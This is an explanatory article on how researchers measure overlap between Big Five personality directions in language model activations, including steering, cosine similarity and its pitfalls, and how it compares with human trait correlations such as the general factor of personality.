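# Are Big Five personality directions in language models independent or correlated?

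## What is a Big Five direction inside a language model?

A Big Five direction is a list of numbers that researchers compute from the internal states of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It works like an arrow pointing from low to high expression of one of the Big Five, the broad personality traits that psychologists most often use to describe how people differ: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (OCEAN). Researchers can use a direction to estimate how strongly its trait shows in the text a model is processing, and to turn the trait up or down while the model writes. They disagree about whether the five directions are independent or overlap.

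### The five traits

Psychologists derived the Big Five largely from the words people use to describe personality. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 of these words from the dictionary, assuming that any important difference between people will have a word for it, according to Noba's *Personality Traits*, an online textbook chapter. Many of the words overlap in meaning. Later researchers used factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few dimensions behind many related ratings, and found five broad traits. Other researchers ran factor analyses on personality questionnaires instead. *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents*, a systematic review, gives these two origins as one reason why the same trait goes by several names.

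Noba describes people at the two ends of each trait roughly as follows.

| Trait | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | down-to-earth, with narrow interests | curious, imaginative, untraditional |
| Conscientiousness | careless, unreliable, prefer acting on the spur of the moment to planning | organised, punctual, hardworking |
| Extraversion | sober and aloof, prefer a quiet evening of reading to a loud party | active, fun-loving, the life of the party |
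| Agreeableness | irritable, uncooperative, quick to assert their own rights | good-natured, forgiving, helpful |
| Neuroticism | calm, secure, unbothered by small annoyances | insecure, constantly worrying about little things |

These are ends of a scale, not types of person, and most people score somewhere in the middle. The scores come from questionnaires. *Weak and unstable prediction of personality from the structural connectome*, a brain-imaging study, used a typical one with twelve statements for each trait, each answered from 0 (strong disagreement) to 4 (strong agreement). Some statements describe the low end of the trait, so the scorer reverses those answers before adding them up, and a 1 becomes a 3. The total for each trait is between 0 and 48.

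Many researchers measure neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability. On a scale from 0 to 48, a neuroticism score of 10 is an emotional stability score of 38. Soto and John renamed the trait negative emotionality in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, because "neurotic" still sounds like a diagnosis in everyday English. None of these names changes what the questionnaire measures, but switching from neuroticism to emotional stability reverses the sign of four of the ten correlations between the five traits. The other six don't involve neuroticism and stay the same.

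### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In the models that personality researchers study, the list is typically a few thousand numbers long. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying how language models work internally, describes two parts in each layer. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

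A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, which is why people in the field call the vector, on its way through the layers, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this picture at the AI company Anthropic, and it has become the standard one. Writing h(L) for the vector after layer L, and F(L) for the computation that layer performs, the rule is

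h(L) = h(L − 1) + F(L)[h(L − 1)]

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the rule repeatedly to show that the final vector equals the starting vector plus the contributions of all the layers. For example, if a token starts at (1, 0), the first layer adds (1, 2), and the second adds (1, −1), the token ends at (3, 1). Real transformers also rescale the vector at several points, which the equation omits for simplicity.

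Here, an activation is the value of this running sum at one layer for one token. A text of 50 tokens in a model with 30 layers yields 1,500 activations, each a list of a few thousand numbers, so anyone who wants a single direction for extraversion has to decide which activations to use.

The running sum also makes it easy for researchers to intervene. A vector they add enters the sum in the same way as a layer's own contribution, and every later layer works from the altered total. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) concludes that because all layers share one stream, it makes sense to study a direction across the whole stream even when researchers found it at one layer.

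### Making a direction and using it

The usual recipe starts from contrast. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, took texts with high and low labels for each trait, 5,000 of each, and ran them through several open models, including Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At a given layer they kept the activation at the last token of each text. They averaged the activations of the high-trait texts, did the same for the low-trait texts, and subtracted the second average from the first. Finally they divided the result by its own length, so that the direction has length 1:

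d = (average high − average low) / length of (average high − average low)

The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two groups of texts have in common, such as grammar or subject matter, and leave what differs between them. That includes the trait, but also any other difference, such as mood if the extraverted texts are also more cheerful.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a model's activations have only two numbers. Two extraverted texts produce (5, 3) and (7, 5), which average (6, 4). Two introverted texts produce (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average (2, 1). The difference between the averages is (4, 3). Dividing this by its length, √(4² + 3²) = 5, gives the extraversion direction d = (0.8, 0.6).

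To measure the trait in a new text, a researcher projects the text's activation onto the direction by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. For an activation h = (3, 1) and the direction (0.8, 0.6), the score is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0. The average score is 7.2 for extraverted texts and 2.2 for introverted texts, so the new text is close to the introverted end.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, built their directions from graded scores instead of two opposed groups. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model from Meta, answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire in the role of 406 fictional characters. For each trait and layer, they then used linear regression to find the direction along which the model's activations best predict the characters' scores. To check that the directions captured more than the questionnaire's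 wording, they projected activations from prompts containing personality adjectives onto them. The directions separated adjectives for the high end of a trait from those for the low end, most clearly in the middle and late layers.

Steering uses the same direction to change the model's output. While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h′ = h + a·d

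The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes towards the low end of the trait. With a = 2, the activation (3, 1) from the toy case becomes (3 + 1.6, 1 + 1.2) = (4.6, 2.2), and its extraversion reading rises from 3.0 to 5.0. Because d has length 1, the reading changes by exactly a.

The effect can be large in real models. When Bhandari and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards extraversion, its extraversion score rose from 2.7 to 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering it the other way lowered the score to 1.5. Too large a multiple damages the writing, so they tuned the multiple a to keep the text acceptably fluent.

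Frising and Balcells got more mixed results. Their vectors shifted the model's choices when it had to pick the five statements that fitted it best from a list of ten about extraversion. Steering made no observable difference when the prompt also described an extraverted character, and it had little effect on open-ended writing. A direction can therefore be good for detecting a trait but weak for controlling it, which matters for any claim about the model's behaviour based on the geometry of the directions.

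### Cosine similarity

To say how far two directions overlap, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. The calculation is to multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

The result is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. If both directions have length 1, the division changes nothing.

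We can add two more directions to the toy model, (0, 1) for emotional stability and (−0.6, 0.8) for conscientiousness. The cosine between extraversion and emotional stability is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. The cosine between extraversion and conscientiousness is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

Steering towards extraversion with strength 2 moved the activation from (3, 1) to (4.6, 2.2). This also raised the emotional stability reading from 1.0 to 2.2, a gain equal to the steering strength times the cosine between the two directions (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The conscientiousness reading stayed at −1.0 because the cosine between its direction and the extraversion direction is 0.

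If the researcher had computed neuroticism instead of emotional stability, the direction would have been (0, −1) and its cosine with extraversion −0.6. The overlap is the same size but has the opposite sign. This matters when comparing studies, because Bhandari and colleagues use neuroticism and Frising and Balcells use emotional stability. In real models, the directions for opposite poles are also opposed, though less perfectly. *PERSONA* (2026), which computes a separate vector for each of a set of opposed characteristics, found strongly negative cosines between the opposites.

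Researchers also use the cosine to check how well a direction matches the examples it was computed from. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) subtracts one activation from the other in each high–low pair of texts and compares the difference with the overall direction. In the toy case, pairing (5, 3) with (1, 2) and (7, 5) with (3, 0) gives cosines of about 0.92 and 0.97, so both differences point nearly the same way as their average. Lower values would mean that the average represents its examples poorly, which would make a cosine between two such averages hard to interpret.

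An activation with thousands of numbers has room for thousands of directions that are all perpendicular to one another, whereas a flat plane has room for only two. The size of the space therefore doesn't force five trait directions to overlap. If they do, the cause is how the model represents the traits or how the researcher computed the directions.

### Why the overlap matters

Anyone who wants to adjust a model's personality needs to know whether the five directions work as five separate controls. For example, a developer may want a more talkative assistant that isn't also more careless or more eager to agree. Pushing an activation along one direction changes its readings on any directions that overlap with it, but not on those perpendicular to it, at least at the layer where the push is applied. Later layers then process the altered activation and may reduce or increase the side effect,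 so only an experiment that steers one trait and scores all five can show how the model's text changes.

Overlap also affects measurement. Adding 2 units of the emotional stability direction to the earlier starting point, (3, 1), gives (3, 3) and raises the extraversion reading from 3.0 to 4.2. Someone monitoring the model by projection would think it had become more outgoing when it had only become calmer. Correcting for this requires reliable estimates of the cosines between the directions.

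The answer also matters scientifically. Noba describes people's scores on the five traits as mostly independent, while other psychologists have found modest correlations that recur often enough to need explaining. Language models learn from text by and about people, so their trait directions might overlap in the same pattern as people's ratings, but they might also overlap in a different pattern or hardly at all. Frising and Balcells leave open whether a model represents personality as several independent factors or as a smaller shared structure with slight deviations. They also allow that the model may not mirror human concepts of personality at all, in which case the familiar trait names could be misleading.

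Bhandari and colleagues and Frising and Balcells describe the relation between Big Five directions in opposing terms. Both groups computed directions for all five traits, used models from the Llama family, and could steer at least some of the models' answers. But they used different texts, model sizes and methods for turning activations into directions, so their disagreement could come from the models or from how each group measured the directions.

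## How is overlap between directions measured, and what counts as near-orthogonal?

Five directions give 25 cosines, which researchers set out in a 5 × 5 matrix. The five on the diagonal compare each direction with itself and equal 1. The other twenty come in identical pairs, because the cosine of openness with extraversion is also the cosine of extraversion with openness, so there are ten distinct pairs of traits. In this invented example, all ten overlap by the same amount:

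| | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **O** | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| **E** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| **A** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| **N** | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1 |

Replacing neuroticism with emotional stability would make all ten cosines 0.4. The average of the signed cosines is 0.08 for this matrix and 0.4 for the version with emotional stability, although the overlap is equally large in both. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.4 either way.

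### The chance baseline

Researchers have no agreed cut-off for calling two directions near-orthogonal. A sensible starting point is the overlap expected by chance between two unrelated directions. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived how the angles between random vectors are distributed. In d dimensions, the probability density of an angle θ is proportional to (sin θ)^(d − 2). All angles are equally likely in two dimensions, but as d grows, the density concentrates around 90 degrees. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) illustrates this with a globe. If one vector points to the north pole, a second random vector most likely points near the equator.

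The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the width of Meta's LLaMA-2 7B model, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. Five random directions form ten pairs, and all ten cosines would stay between −0.044 and 0.044 about 95% of the time.

A cosine of 0.2 is almost 13 standard deviations from 0, so chance does not plausibly explain it. But it corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, and steering along one direction with strength 2 changes the reading on the other by only 0.4. Researchers could reasonably describe this pair as either nearly orthogonal or clearly related.

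The 1/√d baseline also assumes that a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, and accidental differences between two groups of texts tend to be larger along those same directions. If those differences were spread evenly over only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, the cosines between them would have a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, and a cosine of 0.2 would be unremarkable. A researcher can get a more realistic baseline by shuffling the high and low labels among the texts, computing directions from the shuffled groups, and measuring the cosines between those directions.

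### Noise and the split-half check

A low cosine may also mean that the researcher measured the directions badly. A computed direction is the true direction plus some error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random error is nearly perpendicular to everything else, so it makes up part of each vector's length without contributing to the overlap. This pulls the cosine towards 0, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

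observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two directions. A direction's reliability is the cosine between two independent estimates of it, each made from as much data as the original. For example, if two directions have a true cosine of 0.5 and each has a reliability of 0.3, the observed cosine is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

To estimate reliability, a researcher can split the texts for one trait into two halves, compute a direction from each half and take the cosine between them. Each half has only half the data, so the result understates the reliability of the full direction. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) gives for questionnaires, corrects for this:

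r(full) = 2 × r(half) / (1 + r(half))

By the Spearman–Brown formula, a split-half cosine of 0.6 implies a full reliability of 0.75. The formula applies to directions if the errors in the two halves are independent.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* indicates roughly how much data a direction needs. For each of 36 datasets, it compares directions computed from 15 to 150 pairs of texts with a reference direction computed from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. However, the smaller sets were part of the 500, which inflates the agreement. Even pure noise would give a cosine of about √(150/500) = 0.55 at 150 pairs. If the errors are independent from pair to pair, 0.95 here corresponds to about 0.86 between directions computed from two separate sets of 150. That is still good agreement, and would only reduce a true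 cosine of 0.5 to 0.43.

Bhandari and colleagues used thousands of texts for each trait, so they probably had little sampling noise. But directions from random halves of one dataset can agree because the halves share features such as topics and style. A stricter check splits the data by its source. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) did this for emotion directions in a speech model, using recordings from ten speakers. The anger direction from one half of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other half, and 0.60 with the surprise direction. If surprise is as reliable as anger, the corrected cosine between them is 0.60/0.65 = 0.92, which means the two directions are almost the same, although the uncorrected 0.60 looks like a moderate overlap. Sadness was much more distinct, as its cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion.

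Errors shared by two directions can also raise their cosine. In the same experiment, the apparent similarity between emotion directions fell by roughly a third when they came from different speakers. Frising and Balcells used the same characters for all five traits, so shared errors could have affected their cosines too.

### Effective rank

Effective rank summarises all ten cosines in one number. The calculation starts from the eigenvalues of the cosine matrix, five numbers that measure how much of the directions' combined squared length lies along each of five perpendicular axes. They always add up to 5. Dividing each by 5 gives five shares, p₁ to p₅, and the effective rank as a share of its maximum is

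effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / 5

The sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when all five are equal. For five orthogonal directions, every eigenvalue is 1 and every share is 0.2, so the entropy is ln 5 and the effective rank is 5/5 = 100%. If all ten cosines are 0.4, one eigenvalue is 2.6 and the other four are 0.6 each, which gives one share of 0.52 and four of 0.12. Their entropy is 1.358, so the effective rank is 3.89/5 = 78%. Switching between neuroticism and emotional stability doesn't change the result.

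Some researchers instead use singular values, the square roots of these eigenvalues. This makes the shares more equal, so the directions with cosines of 0.4 have an effective rank of 95%. Percentages are therefore hard to compare unless researchers state their formula. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports 97–99% for the Big Five and the Myers–Briggs types, another personality framework. If all ten cosines between five directions are equal, 97% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.13 with eigenvalues and 0.29 with singular values.

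A single number also doesn't show which traits overlap. The effective rank, computed from eigenvalues, is 86% both when one pair of traits has a cosine of 0.8 and the other nine pairs are perpendicular, and when all ten pairs have a cosine of 0.3. In the first case, a developer could steer three of the traits without affecting the reading of any other, but in the second, steering any trait would change the readings of all the others.

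### Why "three components explain most of the variance" needs a floor

Another common way to summarize overlap is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular axes that capture the most variation in a set of vectors. Bhandari and colleagues applied PCA to the five trait directions of four models. The first three components explained 93–96% of the variance, so they concluded that the traits share a low-dimensional space.

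The top three principal components of any five vectors explain at least 60% of the variance. The minimum occurs when the vectors are orthogonal and equally long, because each component then explains 20%. Standard PCA first centres the data by subtracting the average of the five vectors from each of them, which leaves at most four dimensions and raises the minimum for three components to 75%.

This table compares the summaries when all ten cosines are equal.

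| Cosine | Angle | Effective rank (eigenvalues) | Effective rank (singular values) | Top three components, uncentred | Top three components, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 100% | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 84° | 98% | 100% | 64% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 78° | 93% | 98% | 68% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 66° | 78% | 95% | 76% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 48% | 83% | 88% | 75% |

The last column stays the same because centring removes exactly what the five directions have in common. Reversing one trait would change it, though. With cosines of 0.4, using neuroticism instead of emotional stability raises the centred figure from 75% to 84%, even though the directions span the same space.

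Unequal vector lengths also raise the share that three components explain. If one of five orthogonal vectors is twice as long as the others, three components explain 75% without centring. Bhandari and colleagues averaged each trait's directions over several layers, which can leave the five with different lengths. Their 93–96% is still well above what orthogonal vectors would give, so it suggests some overlap, but much less than if orthogonal vectors gave 0%.

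### Cosine and score correlation

Psychologists measure the relation between two traits by correlating people's scores. A researcher can do the same with a model by projecting many texts onto two directions and correlating the two sets of readings. It is tempting to treat the cosine as the same quantity, but the correlation also depends on how the activations vary. For two directions w₁ and w₂ and an activation a,

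corr(w₁·a, w₂·a) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This table shows how much each number in the list varies across texts and how the numbers vary together. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row so they can be multiplied. If the activations vary equally in all directions, Σ cancels out and the formula becomes the cosine. Otherwise, the formula and the cosine can give widely different values.

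In the earlier toy model, the directions for extraversion, (0.8, 0.6), and conscientiousness, (−0.6, 0.8), are perpendicular. Suppose that across many texts the first number in the activation has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then:

- The covariance of the two readings is 4 × 0.8 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = −1.44.
- The extraversion readings have a variance of 4 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.36 = 2.92.
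- The conscientiousness readings have a variance of 4 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.64 = 2.08.

The correlation between the extraversion and conscientiousness readings is −1.44/√(2.92 × 2.08) = −0.58. The first number varies most, and increasing it raises the extraversion reading and lowers the conscientiousness reading, so texts that score high on one tend to score low on the other even though the directions are perpendicular.

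Σ depends on the collection of texts, so the same two directions can have different correlations on job applications and on love letters. Correlations in the examples can also carry over into the directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) shows this for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", had very similar directions, even though the researchers trained each one separately. A cosine between trait directions may likewise reflect which traits occurred together in the example texts.

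### Is the ordinary inner product the right one?

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a single number, and it determines which vectors count as perpendicular. The cosines so far all use the ordinary inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argued in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that there is no obvious reason to prefer this inner product for language models.

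Their argument concerns the model's last step, where the dot product of each word's output vector with the final activation gives that word's score. The scores alone determine the probabilities of the next word. Suppose the difference between the output vectors of "queen" and "king" is (1, 1), and the difference between "roi" (French for king) and "king" is (1, −1). These two differences, one for gender and one for language, are perpendicular. Doubling the first number in every output vector and halving the first number in every final activation leaves every score unchanged. For example, an activation of (3, 1) becomes (1.5, 1), and its dot product with the gender difference is still 4. The probabilities therefore stay the same, so training can't favour one version over the other. But the differences are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.6.

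Park and colleagues therefore chose an inner product based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if a writer can change either one freely without changing the other. Gender and the choice between English and French qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian don't qualify. A causal inner product is one that makes all separable concepts perpendicular. To estimate it, they assumed that knowing one concept's value for a random word from the vocabulary reveals almost nothing about the value of a separable concept. This led them to

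⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. The effect is to rescale the space until the vocabulary varies equally in all directions, a step known as whitening, and then use the ordinary inner product. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions allow other causal inner products and that they had no principle for choosing this one.

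They compared the ordinary inner product with the causal one on 27 concepts, mostly grammatical ones such as singular and plural. They were surprised that most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 7B were nearly perpendicular under both. But the direction from frequent to infrequent words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the ordinary inner product, overlapped with them much less under the causal one. The causal inner product also raised the English-to-French direction's overlap with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish from low to high. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product reflected the concepts' meanings.

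The causal inner product also gives a cosine that equals a correlation. Park and colleagues multiply each concept's direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ to get a second vector, which they use for steering. If we project every token in the vocabulary onto two of these second vectors, the correlation between the two sets of projections equals the causal cosine between the original directions.

However, whitening may itself create the orthogonality measured afterwards. Golechha and colleagues raised this objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, after repeating a later experiment from the same research programme with other words. Words for joy scored around zero on the sadness axis, although opposites should score negative. Categories of random objects, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", were also orthogonal, as were concepts in a model with random,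 untrained output vectors. Whitening makes the vocabulary's vectors as close to mutually orthogonal as the number of dimensions allows, so a cosine near 0 afterwards is weak evidence that a model represents two concepts as independent.

Applying the causal inner product to the Big Five would require further assumptions. It relies on pairs of single words that differ in one concept, and no such pair captures the difference between a conscientious and a careless paragraph. Park and colleagues also don't address the intermediate layers, where researchers usually compute trait directions. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which applies the inner product to languages, also uses only the input and output vectors. A researcher could instead whiten the activations at a middle layer, but the cosines would then depend on which texts were used to estimate the covariance.

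Ordinary cosine is still a legitimate way to measure overlap between directions in the residual stream, as long as researchers state how they made the measurement. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that rotating a space or rescaling it uniformly preserves cosines, but stretching some dimensions more than others does not. Inside an attention block, vectors can be stretched this way without changing the model's output, so the cosines between them are arbitrary. This stretching doesn't affect the residual stream, so it is no reason to reject cosines there.

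Preprocessing can change the measured overlap between directions. Bhandari and colleagues standardised the activations for each trait and layer before computing the directions. Standardising usually involves dividing each dimension by its own standard deviation, which gives dimensions with little variation more weight. If they did this, their cosines may differ from those that the same texts and model would give without standardising.

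## How strongly do the Big Five correlate in people?

People's scores on the five traits correlate modestly. Someone who scores high on conscientiousness is more likely than average to score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Many psychologists still describe the traits as independent, and those who accept the correlations disagree about their cause. Some see evidence of broader traits above the Big Five, while others attribute the correlations to the way people fill in questionnaires.

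### Why the traits have a reputation for independence

The Big Five's reputation for independence comes largely from a choice researchers made when they first extracted the factors. Factor analysis gives each adjective or questionnaire item a loading on each factor, a number that measures how strongly the two are related. The data determine the space that the factors span, but the researcher chooses where to place the axes within it. The usual method, varimax rotation, "imposes rather than finds independent factors" (Digman, 1997), because it keeps the axes perpendicular, which makes the factors uncorrelated whatever the data look like.

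Suppose two factors fully explain people's answers to some items about kindness and some about orderliness. We can draw each item as an arrow of length 1, so that the correlation between two items is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If the kindness arrows all point one way and the orderliness arrows all point 70 degrees away, each kindness item correlates with each orderliness item at 0.34. Varimax keeps its axes 90 degrees apart, so it places each axis 10 degrees outside its group. Each item then has a loading of 0.98 on its own factor and 0.17 on the other. The factors are uncorrelated, but people's total scores on the kindness items and the orderliness items still correlate at 0.34. An oblique rotation, which doesn't require perpendicular axes, would place one axis through each group, and its factors would also correlate at 0.34.

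Papers on language models sometimes call the traits independent without giving this background. *Experiences Build Characters* (Wang, Zhuang and Liu, 2026), which trained versions of Llama-3-8B on different kinds of text and gave each one a Big Five questionnaire, calls the traits "empirically orthogonal constructs" and cites Saucier (2002). But Saucier observed that existing sets of Big Five adjectives were not orthogonal. He selected items for new scales that correlated much less, and found no loss of validity. Psychologists can build nearly orthogonal scales this way, but ordinary scales still correlate, and Wang and colleagues used a different questionnaire from Saucier's. The mistake has little effect on their analysis of pairs of traits, because their regression allows the two traits to correlate.

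### How large the correlations are

Work psychologists often rely on a meta-analysis by van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker (2010), *The General Factor of Personality*, which covers 212 samples and 144,117 people. *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency* (Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers collected the peer-reviewed articles from 2000 to 2008 that reported correlations between the five traits, and averaged the correlations with more weight for larger samples. They also calculated averages corrected for unreliability and for range restriction, which occurs when a sample varies less than the population. For example, a sample of employees may include few very careless people, which usually lowers the correlations between conscientiousness and other traits.

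Unreliable scales weaken correlations, just as noisy estimates weaken the cosine between two directions. In *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness*, a study of 884 people, the reliability was 0.81 for conscientiousness and 0.76 for agreeableness. With these reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.30 would imply a true correlation of 0.30/√(0.81 × 0.76) = 0.38, so it matters whether a published correlation matrix contains observed or corrected values.

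In the same 884 people, neuroticism correlated negatively with conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, while those three correlated positively with one another. Openness correlated more weakly with the other traits.

*The Relationship Between Trait Emotional Intelligence and Personality* gives an idea of the typical size of these correlations. In a principal component analysis of scores from the NEO-FFI, a common Big Five questionnaire, the first component explained 37.9% of the variance, compared with 20% for five uncorrelated traits. If all ten correlations between the traits were equal to r after reversing neuroticism, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 4r. Here it is 5 × 0.379 = 1.90, so r would be 0.22. If the correlations are unequal, their average can't be higher than that. At a correlation of 0.22, one trait accounts for about 5% of the variance in another, so knowing how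 agreeable someone is barely helps in guessing how organised they are.

The correlations also depend on how psychologists collect the ratings. In *Meta-Analytic Five-Factor Model Personality Intercorrelations*, Park, Wiernik and colleagues (2020) compared 44 meta-analytic matrices and found that they differed mainly by questionnaire and by whether people rated themselves or were rated by someone else. Replacing one matrix with another could change a study's conclusions about personality and work. Dunkel and colleagues, by contrast, report that the correlations in the 2010 meta-analysis were rather similar across questionnaires and types of sample. The comparison of 44 matrices is the broader test, so anyone comparing language models with people needs to specify which human matrix they are using.

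### Stability, plasticity and the general factor

Researchers can run a second factor analysis on the correlations between the five traits. Digman did this with 14 samples, which included adults describing themselves, teachers rating students, and peers rating one another. He found two higher-order factors. Alpha, which he associated with socialisation, combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Beta, which he associated with personal growth, combines extraversion and openness.

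In *Higher-order factors of the Big Five predict conformity*, DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins (2002) found the same two factors, which they called stability and plasticity, in a university sample of 245 and a community sample of 222. Simsek, Koydemir and Schutz (2012) list further replications, including one with twins from three cultures. Musek (2007) proposed a single general factor of personality, on which emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism), conscientiousness, agreeableness, extraversion and openness all load positively.

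These proposals imply different patterns of correlation. If two traits correlate only because they share one factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings on it. If each loads on a different factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings and the correlation between the factors. This table uses invented loadings of 0.6 on stability and plasticity and 0.5 on the general factor, with neuroticism reverse-scored as emotional stability.

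| Pairs of traits | Stability and plasticity, uncorrelated | Stability and plasticity, correlated at 0.4 | General factor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with C, A with emotional stability, C with emotional stability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| E with O | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| E or O with A, C or emotional stability (six pairs) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Real data fall between these patterns. In *The Relationship Between Trait Emotional Intelligence and Personality*, neuroticism (reversed), conscientiousness and agreeableness loaded on one component, and openness and extraversion on another, as Digman would expect. People's total scores on the two groups correlated at 0.19. When the researchers extracted a single component instead, four traits loaded between 0.60 and 0.78, but openness loaded at only 0.26. The general factor therefore describes openness poorly, at least on this questionnaire.

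Which of the competing models fits best depends on the data. In *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017), Musek tested them on 21 datasets, judging them partly by the comparative fit index, which is 0 for a model that fits no better than assuming the traits are uncorrelated and 1 for a perfect fit. In a dataset of 51,410 people, two correlated factors and a single general factor both scored 0.93, while two uncorrelated factors scored only 0.37. In a matrix averaged over four questionnaires, two correlated factors scored 0.98 and a single factor scored 0.78.

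Musek also reports that a model with independent traits fits "catastrophically badly", with a fit index of about 0 in every dataset. But the index measures improvement over that same model, so it would be 0 however small the correlations were. The size of the correlations is better evidence against independence.

A good fit for a three-level model is not evidence that a general factor exists above stability and plasticity. If these two correlate at 0.4, a general factor with a loading of √0.4 ≈ 0.63 on each reproduces that correlation exactly, because 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.4. Adding the general factor therefore changes none of the ten correlations the model predicts between the traits, and Musek's results are identical for the models with and without it.

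Musek estimated the strength of the general factor with omega hierarchical, the share of the variance in a total score across all five traits that comes from the general factor. He calculated it twice, once assuming three factors below the general one and once assuming two. Some of the results follow.

| Dataset | Questionnaire | People | Omega, three factors | Omega, two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
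| Cook | Lounsbury inventory | 325 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Big Five Inventory | 17,837 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Revelle and colleagues | International Personality Item Pool | 51,410 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Hartman | NEO-FFI | 292 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Van der Linden and colleagues | various | 144,117 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Buchanan and colleagues | International Personality Item Pool | 2,448 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
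| Digman | various, including ratings by others | 4,496 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Musek says the three-factor values confirm a substantial general factor. However, ten correlations are too few to determine the loadings of five traits on three factors, and the value for Buchanan's data drops from 0.40 to 0.07 when two factors are used instead. The two datasets from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of questionnaire items, also give very different values, so the questionnaire's name alone isn't enough to predict how strong the general factor will look.

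Digman's two-factor model has similar problems. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality* reanalysed his 14 matrices one by one and found that the model fitted poorly or gave improper solutions (impossible estimates, such as a negative variance) in almost all of them. One likely reason is that plasticity has only two traits, extraversion and openness, so the single correlation between them has to determine two loadings.

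### Ratings by more than one person

The main objection to all these factors is that they may reflect bias in the ratings. People with a flattering view of themselves may report being kind, organised, calm, sociable and curious, while harsher self-critics rate themselves low on all five. Psychologists call this the halo effect, a term that goes back to Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. When the traits are scored in the desirable direction, the halo effect raises all ten correlations between them, as a general factor would.

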